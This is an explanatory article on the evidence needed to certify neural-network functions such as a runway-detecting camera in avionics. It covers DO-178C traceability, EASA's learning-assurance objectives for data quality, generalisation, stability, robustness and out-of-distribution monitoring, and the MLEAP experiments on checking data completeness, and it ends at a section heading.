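# Data quality, model stability and out-of-distribution detection as evidence for certifying neural networks in avionics

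## What it takes to certify a learned avionics function

Avionics are the electronic systems aboard an aircraft, such as navigation receivers, cockpit displays and flight-control computers. Most of their behaviour comes from software that people wrote line by line. A learned function instead uses a model, usually a neural network, that developers train on data and then freeze so that the model in flight is the one they tested. A common example is a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. Developers use a trained model for this because nobody knows how to write rules that describe a runway in every light and weather condition.

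Before such a system can enter service, an aviation authority must approve it. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both have an established method for approving ordinary software, which depends on tracing every line of code to a requirement. A trained network has no such lines to trace, so its developers have to provide other evidence.

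### How ordinary airborne software wins approval

Authorities approve avionics software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The authority and the manufacturer first agree on which regulations apply. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a method that the authority accepts for showing that the design meets a rule.

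Industry bodies write most of these methods. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, and EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) treats it as equivalent to the European ED-79B. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the standards fit together. A companion standard, ARP4761A, guides the safety assessment, whose results feed the system design under ARP4754B. The software requirements are then handled under DO-178C, the software standard of 2011. None of these standards is compulsory. EASA's guidance on using DO-178 for airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means", and an applicant may propose another that gives equivalent safety. An applicant with a learned function has to take this alternative route.

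Certification starts well before anyone writes code, when engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or misbehaved. Each resulting effect on the aircraft or the people in it is called a failure condition, whatever combination of failures and errors caused it. For large aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits how often each may occur. The last column gives the software level that normally goes with each class.

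| Failure class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, routine extra work | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D |
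| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | none | E |

A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Rushby reconstructs the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour by considering a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of no more than roughly one in 10⁹ hours.

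These numbers belong to the failure conditions of systems. They are not failure rates for software, and people confuse the two often enough that DO-178C contains a warning. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote it: developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Hardware corrodes and tires, at rates that engineers can measure. A program has no such mechanism. Daniels and Tudor imagine one with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs: it works perfectly 65,535 times and then, on the next run, is certain to fail. (Other researchers reply that nobody knows when the fatal input will arrive, so that failures are random for practical purposes. The dispute is an old one.)

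When Airbus objected that an assurance level is not a safety objective, EASA answered that an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. The level depends on the worst failure condition to which the software can contribute, and it determines how much the developer has to do. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software verification tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for Level A, 69 for Level B and 62 for Level C. Someone independent of the developer has to do the checking for 33 of the Level A objectives and 8 of the Level C objectives.

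Rushby admits that it is puzzling why more evidence of correctness should lead to a lower rate of failure. Rushby endorses the explanation that Level A software is more likely than Level B software to be completely free of dangerous faults. This explanation fits learned functions poorly, because their developers do not expect perfection and report an error rate from the first day of training.

### No weight answers to a requirement

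Traceability is central to DO-178C. Suppose a conventional function is required to announce "five hundred" when the aircraft descends through 500 feet. A developer can point to the lines of code that compare the measured height with 500, the tests that exercise those lines just above and just below the threshold, and the test results. Developers trace from requirements to code to show that every requirement was implemented, and from code back to requirements to show that no code is present without a reason, because stray code can do things nobody intended.

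The runway detector is a neural network, which is a long formula. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and its outputs might be the positions of the runway's four corners in the image. Layers of nodes connect the inputs to the outputs. Each node takes the values x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer and computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the multipliers w are the weights, b is the bias, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A large network has millions of weights and biases.

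Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts from random weights, feeds in an image on which someone has marked the runway corners, and measures how far the output is from the marks. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through many thousands of images, the errors are small and the developer freezes the weights.

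No single weight in a neural network implements a requirement such as finding the runway from two nautical miles in light haze. Each weight contributes to finding runways in haze and in sunshine, and to ignoring motorways, so changing it alters all of these a little. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, add that different inputs activate different subsets of the parameters, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter through to the output. Tracing from a weight back to a requirement also fails, because the only justification for the weight's value is that it lowered the error on the training images.

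*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, concludes that with machine learning, tracing can no longer show that the implementation is complete, and the usual activities can no longer exclude unintended behaviour. The written requirement is also incomplete, because no text covers every way a runway can look. Developers instead use millions of images and, as Vidot and colleagues put it, bet that the data will complete the requirement.

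Testing provides weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary code. At Level A, developers derive tests from the requirements and measure which branches of the code those tests exercise. A branch that no test reaches indicates a missing requirement or dead code. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition and has few branches, so developers can run nearly all of it with a few images and learn almost nothing about the weights.

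DO-178C still works for the program that carries out the multiplications and for the routines that prepare the image and pass on the result, because these are ordinary software. Only the learned parameter values lack a justification. Durand and colleagues conclude that if a parameter comes from data, the data must satisfy the requirements, and authorities must scrutinize the data as they now scrutinize code. EASA calls the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model "learning assurance" and has broken them down into numbered objectives.

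In a notional hazard table, Durand and colleagues class "runway not detected" as major and give the detector a probability target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. DO-178C does not provide for such a number on a software item, but it is hard to avoid for a learned function. Durand and colleagues report EASA's view that an estimate of this kind is necessary but not sufficient.

### Three sets of data

Developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The algorithm computes the weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices that the algorithm does not, such as how many layers to use or when to stop training. Because they check the validation results repeatedly, their choices gradually come to fit those particular examples, and a good validation score is no longer impartial evidence. The test set is therefore reserved for judging the finished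 model. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team hold it, so that the developers never see it.

The training and test sets have to be independent. If a camera records thirty frames a second and neighbouring frames from one approach end up in both sets, the test mostly measures how well the network has memorised its training data.

An authority wants to know how the model will perform on approaches that nobody has flown yet. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the development data and its expected error in operation. Nobody can measure the expected operational error in advance, so developers use the error on a test set to estimate it. If a detector misses the runway in 1% of training images and 4% of test images, the estimated gap is three percentage points. The reliability of this estimate depends on how closely the test images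 resemble real operations.

### Where the function has to work

To judge that resemblance, somebody first has to state what real operations are. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the learned function is meant to work. For an invented landing camera it might read:

- distance to the runway threshold: 0.5 to 3 nautical miles
- angle from the extended centreline: up to 3° on either side
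- height of the sun: at least 5° above the horizon
- visibility: at least 8 kilometres
- runway surface: paved, dry or wet

Each data requirement refers to this list. A data quality requirement is a stated, checkable condition that a data set must meet, for instance that every marked runway corner lies within two pixels of the true one. Completeness means that the set contains enough examples from every part of the ODD, including combinations of conditions. A set with thousands of images of wet runways and thousands taken under a low sun is still incomplete if no image shows a wet runway under a low sun. Representativeness means that conditions appear in the set in the proportions expected in operation. If one landing in ten takes place on a wet runway, about one image in ten should show a wet runway.

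Representativeness and completeness can conflict. A data set that keeps true proportions may hold only three images of some rare and dangerous combination of conditions, and adding more distorts those proportions. Durand and colleagues suggest including the rare cases in the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out that this kind of completeness also depends on having a complete list of parameters. If nobody thought to list snow banks beside the runway, counting images will not reveal the omission.

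Other terms describe the model. Learning-algorithm stability means that small changes in the training data or the random starting point produce a model that behaves nearly the same. For example, if one training image in a hundred is replaced and the model is retrained, the new detector should place the corners where the old one did. Trained-model stability means that small, ordinary changes in the input to a frozen model change its output only slightly, as when a thin cloud dims the scene and the predicted corners shift by a pixel. Robustness is acceptable behaviour under adverse inputs, such as a raindrop on the lens, an approach at the edge of the ODD, or a pattern painted on the ground to deceive the camera. Agogino and colleagues collect several competing definitions of robustness, some of which match what others call stability, so a claim that a network is "robust" means little unless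 its author specifies what the network is robust against.

### Inside the domain, outside the data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those that the training data represent. The ODD specifies the conditions in which the function is intended to operate, while the training distribution depends on which images the developers managed to collect. An input from inside the ODD can therefore be OOD, and one from outside the ODD can still resemble the training data.

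| | Training data include similar images | Training data include nothing similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Dry runway at noon, two miles out | Wet runway under a low sun, a combination that the collection flights missed |
| **Outside the ODD** | Approach seen from 3.2 miles, when the collection flights recorded from 4 miles | Grass strip under snow |

The upper right cell is the dangerous one. Every parameter is within its limits, so the crew has every reason to trust the camera, but the network's training did not prepare it for the scene. Better coverage of the listed combinations would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them, because an image contains far more than five parameters. For example, a closed runway with large crosses painted on it can be within the limits for all five.

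Agogino and colleagues argue instead that every input consistent with the ODD is in-distribution by definition, because developers sample their data according to the ODD. That would follow if the sampling were perfect and the parameters captured everything visible to the camera. But they call complete sampling infeasible in the same report, which is reason enough to distinguish between an input being consistent with the ODD and being in-distribution.

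The distinction determines what equipment the aircraft needs. A runtime monitor is a component that checks inputs, internal values or outputs in flight and can reject the model's output. One kind could compare position, time of day and reported weather with the limits of the ODD, without examining the image. It would reject the harmless approach from 3.2 miles but accept the wet runway in the glare. A monitor has to examine the image or the values inside the network to catch the second case.

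A certification authority cannot trace each weight in a neural network to a requirement, so it has to assess the system as a whole. It asks whether the data were adequate for the stated domain, whether the model behaves steadily both when developers retrain it and when its inputs vary slightly, and whether anything on board detects unfamiliar inputs in flight.

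## Which certification objectives this evidence is meant to meet

EASA's Concept Paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) lists specifically what an applicant should show about a learned function. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system works with one as a team. The invented landing camera belongs to Level 1 if it only shows the pilot where the runway is. EASA numbers each objective and, for many, describes an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is one it expects to accept.

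EASA calls these objectives usable but not yet definitive, and it limits where applicants may use them. For now, it will not accept a learned function that contains an item at Level A or B, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives still lack a method. The runway detector could fall within this limit, since Durand and colleagues class its failure as major, which normally leads to Level C. An applicant also may not give the network a lower level than its surroundings by arguing that other items in the same component would catch its errors. EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service.

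### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw the development of airborne systems as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests that check each layer of the product against the requirements opposite. EASA adds a second dip, so that the letter becomes a W:

1. The applicant writes requirements for the learned function, its ODD and its data.
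2. Developers collect, label and prepare the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the measures of success.
4. They train the model and compare versions on the validation set.
5. They test the trained model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, which EASA calls the inference model.
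7. They test the inference model, first alone and then with the camera and the other equipment.
8. They confirm that the checks on data and training were complete, and verify the original requirements.

The second dip of the W-shaped process exists because the model in the aircraft differs slightly from the trained one. Developers may have changed its file format, arithmetic and processor. The applicant therefore measures performance, stability and robustness again on the inference model, under objectives IMP-08 to IMP-10. Ordinary software around the network follows the traditional V-shaped process in parallel.

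Developers repeat parts of this process many times. EASA warns that if they add images or change the training because of disappointing results at step 5, they may invalidate the test set, because it has then guided their choices as a validation set does. For the landing camera, a new independent test set could require another expensive season of flights.

### Requirements on the data

The applicant writes down the data quality requirements under objective DA-04. These must cover the data's relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Objectives DM-01 to DM-07 then apply to the data throughout the project.

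Under DM-01 the applicant identifies sources and collects data to suit the ODD. DM-02 requires labels to meet the same requirements whether employees or a supplier create them. Under DM-03 and DM-04 developers define and document how they clean the data, for instance how they fill in missing values. DM-05 covers features that engineers compute by hand, such as a speed derived from positions and times. This objective seldom matters for images, because image networks usually learn their own features. Under DM-06 the applicant divides the data into three sets, and DM-07 requires verification at every step.

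EASA describes several methods for DM-07. To examine completeness, an applicant can divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each. If the developers of the landing camera use five bands of distance, four of sideways angle, four of sun height, three of visibility and two kinds of surface, they get 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 cells. An empty cell could be one that combines a wet runway with a low sun. For representativeness, standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of a simple quantity, such as altitude or image brightness, with the distribution expected in service. EASA concedes that such quantities may be too simple for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. For images, it relies on MLEAP, a research project it commissioned, and on case-by-case expert judgement.

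A later objective, LM-16, requires the applicant to evaluate the trained model on all pairs of ODD parameters. The bands above give 127 pairs of values, far fewer than the 480 cells. Testing pairs would expose a weakness on wet runways under a low sun, but it could miss one that appears only when the air is also hazy.

EASA tells applicants to look for errors that people introduce when they clean data by removing supposed outliers. The odd-looking images that an engineer deletes may be the only examples of a rare approach. Other errors come from collecting data with one camera and flying with another. The applicant must also be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation in between. This restores some traceability, because an auditor can follow an image from the aircraft that recorded it to the training set.

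EASA's glossary defines two data sets as independent when they share no data and also have "a certain level of statistical independence", but the method it anticipates under DM-07 mentions only the absence of common data points. Two sets could split neighbouring video frames from the same approach between them and still pass that test. An applicant would do better to follow the glossary and keep each flight, or each airport, entirely in one set.

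### Generalisation, bias and variance

The next group of objectives concerns how well results on the data predict performance in operation. Under LM-04, the applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are upper limits on the generalisation gap that hold with a given probability. Under LM-14, the applicant checks these bounds on the test set.

EASA admits that the classical bounds are often too loose to be useful for large models such as neural networks, unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests computing a bound from a large test set instead. An applicant who does this computes the LM-04 bound from the same data meant for checking it under LM-14, so LM-14 adds nothing unless the applicant holds back another data set.

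Such a bound also applies only to data from the same distribution as the training data, because EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from that distribution. If the images under-represent wet runways, a bound computed from them holds for a mixture of approaches with fewer wet runways than the aircraft will encounter in service. EASA therefore makes completeness and representativeness of the data prerequisites for any bound.

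LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning, or training on labelled examples) deals with the choice of model family. EASA wants a model complex enough to keep bias low and simple enough to keep variance low. Bias is error that comes from a model too simple for its task. For example, a network that cannot account for slope will misplace the corners of sloping runways however many images it is trained on. Variance is sensitivity to the particular training sample. A very flexible network can learn the quirks of its images, so another sample of equal quality would have produced a noticeably different detector. To estimate both, developers can divide the data into, say, ten parts and train ten times, leaving out a different part each time.

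The same objective includes evidence that the training process is reproducible. A developer who repeats a run with the same data, software and random seed may well get identical weights. This helps an auditor confirm where the model came from, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a different seed.

Under LM-11, the applicant analyses the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA lists the disturbances to consider: replaced training examples, added noise, wrong labels, a different random starting point, and different training settings. It does not specify a number of retrainings or a measure of how far two models may differ. The wording is also softer than in the neighbouring LM-12 and LM-13, under which the applicant performs and documents a verification rather than providing "an analysis".

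### Stability is not robustness

LM-12 concerns the trained model, with its weights frozen. EASA defines the stability of a model f in a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, such as an image, x′ is a slightly altered copy, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. If the inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs must differ by less than ε. For the landing camera, δ might be the sensor noise on a dim evening and ε a shift of two pixels in the predicted corners. The applicant has to verify this throughout the ODD, including edge cases, where one parameter takes a rare value, and corner cases, where at least two do.

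The stability formula does not use the correct answer. A detector that reports the same four corners for every image is perfectly stable but useless, so a stability result has value only alongside an accuracy result.

LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. Its tests include edge and corner cases (such as snow and fog), OOD inputs, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model fail. EASA regards formal methods, which prove a property mathematically for a whole set of inputs, as promising here, but notes that they currently work only locally, near particular inputs.

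LM-12 and LM-13 differ in the disturbance they test, not in the part of the ODD they cover, since both include edge and corner cases. For LM-12, an applicant could add normal sensor noise to an image of a foggy approach. For LM-13, the fog itself is the disturbance, and the applicant tests whether the detector still finds the runway.

The general AI standards of ISO and IEC do not make this distinction. ISO/IEC 22989, their vocabulary of AI, defines robustness broadly as maintaining performance under any circumstances. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, treats stability as one of the properties used to assess robustness. In this usage, a proof that small changes in brightness never move the corners by more than two pixels is a robustness result.

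The difference between the ISO/IEC and EASA uses of "robustness" matters to an applicant who buys a network or a test tool. A supplier's report may state, correctly in ISO/IEC terms, that the network's robustness has a formal proof. In EASA's terms, the same report could support LM-12 but fail to address most of LM-13, because it includes no snow, no OOD images and no attack larger than the proven limit. The safest course is to ignore the report's heading and list the disturbances it covers, their sizes, and the part of the ODD in which they were applied. EASA's glossary adds slightly to the confusion by using "robustness" as an umbrella term for both generalisation and behaviour in adverse conditions.

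### Objectives for monitoring in flight

The monitoring objectives are in the chapter on explainability and have the prefix EXP. Under EXP-04, the system indicates the level of confidence in each output. Under EXP-05, it monitors whether its inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". EXP-06 covers the same kind of check on outputs, and EXP-07 covers it for the confidence level. Under EXP-08, the applicant ensures that the results are recorded.

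It is easy to check whether a single image falls within a specified range, such as the sun being at least five degrees above the horizon. Checking a distribution is harder because it takes many images. Over a thousand approaches, an operator can see that low sun has become twice as common as the developers assumed, and EASA wants applicants to look for such drift in recorded data. This helps the fleet over months, but not the crew on a single approach.

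The crew may face a wet runway in glare that is inside the ODD but unlike any training image. EASA covers this case in DA-02, which requires the applicant to include OOD detection in the operational requirements. The applicant later verifies all of these requirements under DA-10. LM-13 can't replace that verification, because its OOD tests show how the network behaves on unusual images. A network can behave badly on an image that a monitor would have rejected, so these tests don't show whether detection works.

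EASA calls an input an outlier when at least one parameter listed in the ODD is out of range. A "novelty", such as the closed runway with painted crosses, is within every listed range but reveals a gap in the ODD, because it would lie outside the ODD if the developers had thought of one more parameter.

If the evidence on the data or the model is incomplete, the applicant can add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation (SRM-01 and SRM-02), such as a monitor that disables the learned function and switches to a conventional backup. This mitigation may make up for partial learning assurance, but never for gaps in the safety assessment.

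| Objective | Evidence | Method that EASA anticipates | Left to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Written data quality requirements | Start from ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data | Every threshold |
| DM-01 to DM-06 | Records of collection, labelling, preparation and division | Planned sampling, documented cleaning, three separate sets | Sources, suppliers, share of synthetic data |
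| DM-07 | Verification of the data at each step | Cell counts, statistical tests, comparison of sets, expert judgement | Size of cells, examples per cell, choice of test |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A numerical bound on the generalisation gap, and a check of it | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set | Size of the gap, probability, measure of error |
| LM-07-SL | A justified model family and reproducible training | Held-out data, repeated training on resampled data | Acceptable bias and variance |
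| LM-11 | Analysis of how disturbed training alters the model | Replaced or mislabelled examples, new random starts | Number of retrainings, permitted difference |
| LM-12 | Verified stability across the whole ODD | Tests with expected disturbances such as sensor noise | δ, ε and how to measure them |
| LM-13 | Verified robustness in adverse conditions | Edge, corner, OOD and adversarial tests; formal methods locally | Choice of cases, acceptable loss of performance |
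| DA-02 | A requirement for detecting OOD inputs | None | Detector, rates of missed and false alarms |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of inputs against the ODD | None | Parameters, limits, time over which to judge a distribution |
| EXP-04, EXP-06, EXP-07 | An indication of confidence; monitoring of outputs and confidence | A computed confidence level | Limits of acceptable output and confidence |

### The applicant sets the pass mark

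The last column of the table is long because EASA deliberately leaves the numbers to the applicant. Under LM-02, the applicant defines the measures of bias, variance, stability and robustness and sets their acceptable levels, which "generally depend on the use case". For stability, EASA adds only that the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD.

A careless or cynical applicant could therefore pass by choosing a tiny δ and a generous ε. The link to the safety assessment guards against this. When these values do not follow from a higher requirement, the applicant must validate them and give them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who need a reason for the numbers. Suppose each pixel of the landing camera covers 0.02°. An error of two pixels is then 0.04°, which at three nautical miles misplaces a runway corner by about four metres. Flight-control engineers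 know how to determine whether the aircraft can tolerate that error at that distance, and their answer can justify ε or rule it out.

Other levels, such as how many images each of the 480 cells needs or how closely ten retrained detectors must agree, are hard to derive from any aircraft requirement. For these, the applicant proposes a figure and the authority accepts or refuses it, and neither has much precedent to follow.

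### What is in force, and what is still a proposal

The Concept Paper is guidance and becomes binding only when EASA writes it into the conditions for a particular project. EASA prepared for this with a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective of the Concept Paper. A special condition is an additional requirement for a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA wrote this one to supplement CS-23, the specifications for smaller aeroplanes, after applicants proposed using neural networks in their systems. It refers to Issue 01 of the Concept Paper, from December 2021, not the fuller Issue 02.

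On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as its response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to all of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any technology. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the text allows "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

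*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the task say that it intends to amend all related certification specifications and their means of compliance, so the change will eventually reach the documents avionics developers use every day.

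The guidance is still changing. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, the last issue in its current plan. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. The additions cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules; and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. They mostly fall outside the subject of frozen networks trained on labelled examples. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed representative data, generalisation and robustness among the topics to raise with an applicant. The numbering of the objectives may change more than their substance. In slides on NPA 2025-07, EASA kept some of the ethics objectives as they were and moved parts of others into different chapters. A developer who plans around Issue 02 should therefore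 record what each piece of evidence demonstrates, not only a label such as LM-12.

There is not yet an industry standard that does for learned functions what DO-178C does for code. EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe and SAE's G-34 in the United States are writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. In October 2026 it was still a draft, with publication planned for December. EASA counts on this work to refine several of its anticipated methods, including those for defining the ODD and the data requirements. Once the standard is published, an authority must still recognise it as a means of compliance.

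### The American route

The FAA has issued no comparable list of numbered objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles: proceed in steps, match the assurance to the risk, treat a model that is frozen before flight differently from one that keeps learning, and build on industry standards. The agency works out the details for each project in issue papers, which record a certification question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they reach. The FAA does not normally publish these papers because they describe a company's unreleased design.

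The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues supplies some of the missing detail by recommending which evidence a certifier should ask for, but NASA does not approve civil aircraft, so this is only advice. The report also warns about parameters that nobody thought to list. EASA's scheme is weak on this point because the only check it anticipates for the list is an expert review, under DA-07, and experts who left the snow banks off the list may miss them again when they review it.

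The best argument for the FAA's approach is that nobody yet knows which evidence predicts safe operation. LM-04 shows the danger of writing objectives early. Every applicant it applies to must supply a bound, but EASA itself says that existing theory seldom makes such bounds tight enough for large networks. In an issue paper, the FAA and one applicant can agree on evidence that suits a single runway detector. The FAA can then see how the detector performs in service and ask the next applicant for better evidence.

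The strongest argument for EASA's approach of publishing its objectives in advance is the cost of data. A company has to decide which airports, seasons and kinds of weather to record years before it applies for approval, and it can plan those flights only if it knows what evidence the authority will want. A public list also lets outsiders find weaknesses in it while they are still easy to fix, and gives smaller companies the same information as those that have already been through a certification project.

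The European and US routes are more alike in practice than they appear. EASA also applies its special condition project by project, and applicants negotiate the acceptable levels with both authorities. The routes differ most for the second applicant, which in Europe starts with the same published objectives as the first, but in the United States may have to work out again what the first applicant and the FAA agreed in private, at least until ED-324/ARP6983 gives both authorities a common text.

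## Checking completeness and representativeness: the MLEAP experiments

EASA relies on the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) for verifying image data under objective DM-07. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of European Union funding (EASA, 2024). LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, handled the work on data. Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus, handled generalisation, and Numalis, which sells software for analysing neural networks, handled stability and robustness. The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the consortium's and do not commit the agency.

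The consortium worked with three functions, each with a different kind of data:

- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, advises a turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its data are tables of numbers, which a neural network has to reproduce.
- An inspection system looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of an aircraft's skin. The target is 95% accuracy.
- A speech-to-text system transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. It may get at most one word in ten wrong, whatever the noise or the speaker's accent.

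Only ACAS Xu steers an aircraft. The photographs and recordings are still relevant to a landing camera because, like the camera's images, they cannot be fully described with a few parameters.

LNE reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and picked the methods that looked usable. It tried them on practice data, such as handwritten digits, photographs of weeds and the Titanic passenger list, and then applied the ones that remained to the aviation data.

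### Counting cells

The most direct check of completeness is to count the data points in each cell of the parameter space, as EASA suggests. With more than three parameters, each cell is a hypercube, a box with one dimension per parameter. The developer compares each count with a minimum fixed in advance to find the cells that need more data, which a flight-test team can then collect.

The difficulty is the number of cells. Cutting the ranges of six parameters into ten bins each gives 10⁶, or one million. Suppose a developer collects a million examples, spread at random and evenly over the whole ODD. Any one example misses a given cell with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so all of them miss it with probability

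(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

About 37% of the cells are therefore empty, and another 37% contain a single example. Reducing the expected number of empty cells to one would take about 13.8 million examples.

Real flights cover the cells less well than this because they cluster in ordinary conditions. A cell that occurs once in a million approaches has the same 37% chance of being empty after a million approaches, and most developers will have far fewer. Some cells will always be empty because the weather or the aircraft's performance makes the combination impossible. Someone has to decide whether each empty cell is impossible or the collection flights missed it.

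Using wider bins hides the problem without improving the data. With five bins per parameter there are only 15,625 cells, and the same million examples average 64 per cell, so an empty cell becomes very unlikely. Since EASA lets the applicant choose the cell size, an authority should ask why each bin is as wide as it is and whether the function behaves much the same throughout it.

ACAS Xu is a rare case of full coverage. Six numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. In the consortium's data these take 39, 41, 41, 12, 12 and 10 different values, which makes 94,404,960 combinations. This is exactly the number of rows in EASA's report, so every combination is included. The designers could achieve this because they compute the table rather than record encounters in flight, but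 there is no such table for camera images.

### Settling for pairs

Software testers have long had the same problem of too many combinations, and they often settle for covering all pairs, as EASA does in LM-16. This pairwise coverage requires that, for every two parameters, each combination of their bins appears in at least one example. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, which makes 1,500 in total. Each example fills 15 of them. A thousand random examples will very probably fill all 1,500, but they will occupy at most 0.1% of the million cells.

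The gap between those two figures is what pairwise coverage misses. Four images are enough to show it:

| Image | Runway | Sun | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | High | Clear |
| 2 | Dry | Low | Hazy |
| 3 | Wet | High | Hazy |
| 4 | Wet | Low | Clear |

Every pair of conditions appears in this set, but no image shows a wet runway under a low sun in haze. The developer can instead require every combination of three conditions. This raises the number of combinations to cover from 1,500 to 20,000, and combinations of four may still be missing.

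Software testers can also use just one example per combination, because a program that fails on a combination will usually fail on it every time. Training works by repetition, so a single example may have no lasting effect on the weights. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination occurs in the training data, and how performance changes when the frequencies are skewed. In their pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, hosted by the US standards institute NIST, they trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on one open-source data set. Skewing the frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. The usual measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

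The experiment is evidence against the idea that a fixed number of examples per cell will be enough for every function, but it is too small to show how many images of rain a runway detector needs. The developer has to train the model and then check its errors in each cell.

### Finding the largest gaps

A list of 370,000 empty cells is of little use. Graph-based analysis, which LNE took from a 2019 paper by Asudeh and colleagues, shortens such a list by looking for the most general description of each gap.

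The method works with patterns, which fix some parameters and leave the others open. For the landing camera, "wet runway, anything else" is a pattern, and "wet runway, low sun, anything else" is a narrower one. The developer sets a threshold, say 100 images, and a program counts the images that match each pattern, working from general to specific or the other way round. Suppose 900 images show a wet runway and 600 show a low sun, but only 12 show both. The program reports the combination because it falls below the threshold while both broader patterns meet it. It then skips everything narrower, since a wet runway under a low sun in haze can match at most 12 images. The camera's 480 cells belong to a graph of 1,800 patterns, including the cells themselves, but the developer may have to read only a few lines of the program's output.

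No ready-made program existed, so LNE wrote one and checked it on the 891 passengers in its Titanic data. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal, so LNE had to run the analysis at 25%, 50% and 75% of the passengers and compare the results. The team suggested automating that choice, but a program cannot determine how many examples are enough.

The analysis of the air traffic recordings used labels for the speaker's gender, role and accent. The scarcest pairs it found were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents, along with several of the roles. The developers can now test the transcriber on those speakers. But the result depends entirely on the labels. Many recordings had "unknown" as the speaker's role, and nobody had documented the codes for the others, so LNE had to guess that P stood for pilot and C for controller.

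The inspection photographs had too few labels for the method to work. It might work better on runway images, because an aircraft records its position and the time with every frame, and developers can use these to compute the distance and angle to the runway and the height of the sun. Haze and wet tarmac are harder to label, since someone has to look at the image or find a weather report from the right minute.

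### Plotting what nobody has labelled

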